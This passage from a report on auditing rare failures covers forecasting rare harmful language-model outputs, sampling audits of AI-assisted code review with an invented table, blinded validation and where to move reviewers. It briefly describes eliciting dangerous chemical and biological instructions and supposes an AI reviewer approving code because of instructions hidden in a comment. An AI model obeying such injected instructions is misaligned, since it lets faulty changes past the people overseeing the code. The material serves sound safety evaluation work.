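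"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests its forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Each request has some probability of getting the model to give the harmful instructions. Using up to 1,000 requests, the method forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate is the more dangerous error because it could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

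The forecasts depend on later requests resembling the test requests. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt to the model, but they did not study such changes. Ten values are also few to extrapolate from. The method can require a lot of computation, since sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests takes 100,000 runs, although developers can sometimes calculate the probability of a particular answer directly.

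Jones and colleagues did not study AI reviewers. The AI code reviewers described earlier found only about a third of the bugs that people had missed, a failure common enough to discover without a forecast. Their forecasting method would be more useful for rare and dangerous behaviour, such as an AI reviewer approving a change because of instructions hidden in a comment. A team could run the reviewer many times on each of several hundred such changes and measure how often it approves each one.

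### An audit of AI-assisted code review

A software company could combine several of these methods to audit its review process. The table uses invented numbers to show what the company might find among 10,000 changes if it sampled every group, including changes that the AI never read.

| What happened to the change | Number | Sampled | Faulty in sample | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers sent it back for correction | 800 | 100 | 75 | 600 |
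| A person approved it after AI review | 5,200 | 200 | 4 | 104 |
| The AI alone approved it | 3,600 | 300 | 3 | 36 |
| Neither the AI nor a person read it | 400 | 200 | 10 | 20 |

Review caught an estimated 600 of 760 faulty changes, or 79%. An elusion test of only the changes that the AI alone approved would have found about 36 of the 160 that review missed. If the company had also assumed that all 800 rejected changes were faulty, it would have estimated recall at 800/(800 + 36), or 96%.

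The changes that nobody read have the highest fault rate, at 5%, so the next review would find the most faults there. But people had approved 104 of the 160 missed faulty changes (65%), so most of the misses are among the changes that received the most attention. These estimates are rough, because four faults in a sample of 200 are compatible with about 30 to 260 faulty changes among those that people approved.

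The people who read the sample should not have written or reviewed the changes, and they should not see the AI's comments or know which group a change came from. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues stress in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that recall estimates are valid only if the people judging the sample are independent of the process under test. The groups should also be mixed, because readers who know that reviewers passed every item may expect to find nothing.

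After recording a verdict, the reader could look at the AI's comments and decide whether to change the verdict. In the Redgrave study, the expert did this for 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, and changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody knows whether the AI corrected him or merely persuaded him, and that the researchers didn't test whether its comments could also lead him to change his verdict on documents he had marked relevant. The company should therefore show readers the AI's comments on both kinds of verdict and ask another expert, who hasn't seen the comments, to settle the disagreements.

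For each sampled change, the company should record:

- the group it came from and its chance of selection, without which nobody can calculate the estimates in the table
- the version of the AI and the files it actually read
- the reader's verdict before and after seeing the AI's comments
- the severity of any fault, and whether an existing test had ever run the faulty code

Reading the 800 sampled changes would take 400 hours at half an hour each. A smaller company could spread the work over a year, but it would have to start a new estimate whenever it changed the AI model, because an update can alter which faults the model misses.

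A hospital could sample mammograms in much the same way and have radiologists read them without seeing the AI's score. But it can't give every woman in the sample a biopsy, so it would also have to follow them for years to learn which cancers both the AI and the radiologists had missed.

### Whether common checks suffer

A manager might object that moving effort to rare cases weakens the checks on common ones. In the earlier online shop example, the reviewed checkout code produced one failure a year and the unreviewed recovery routine produced ten. If the company moved all of its reviewers to the recovery routine and they were equally effective there, checkout would produce ten failures a year and recovery one, so the total would still be eleven.

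The objection also applies to the two strata of 95,000 and 5,000 items. Moving 5,000 reviews to the small stratum finds 66.5 more faults, but programmers may be careful with the large stratum partly because they expect someone to read their work. If the large stratum's fault rate rose from 0.1% to 0.17% after the reviewers left, and nobody caught the 66.5 additional faults, they would cancel the gain. The company would need to examine about 43,000 items before the move and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, even if the examiners missed nothing.

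Moving duplicate checks first is safer. Suppose two people read each of 5,000 items in the large stratum. The first reader finds 3.5 of the five faults on average, and the second finds about one of the remaining 1.5. Moving the second readers to the small stratum would miss that one fault but find about 70 others, if the rate there really is 2%. Every item in the large stratum that had a reader would still have one, so programmers would have less reason to become careless. The company could start with a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare the faults that later appear in their common code with those in the other teams' common code.
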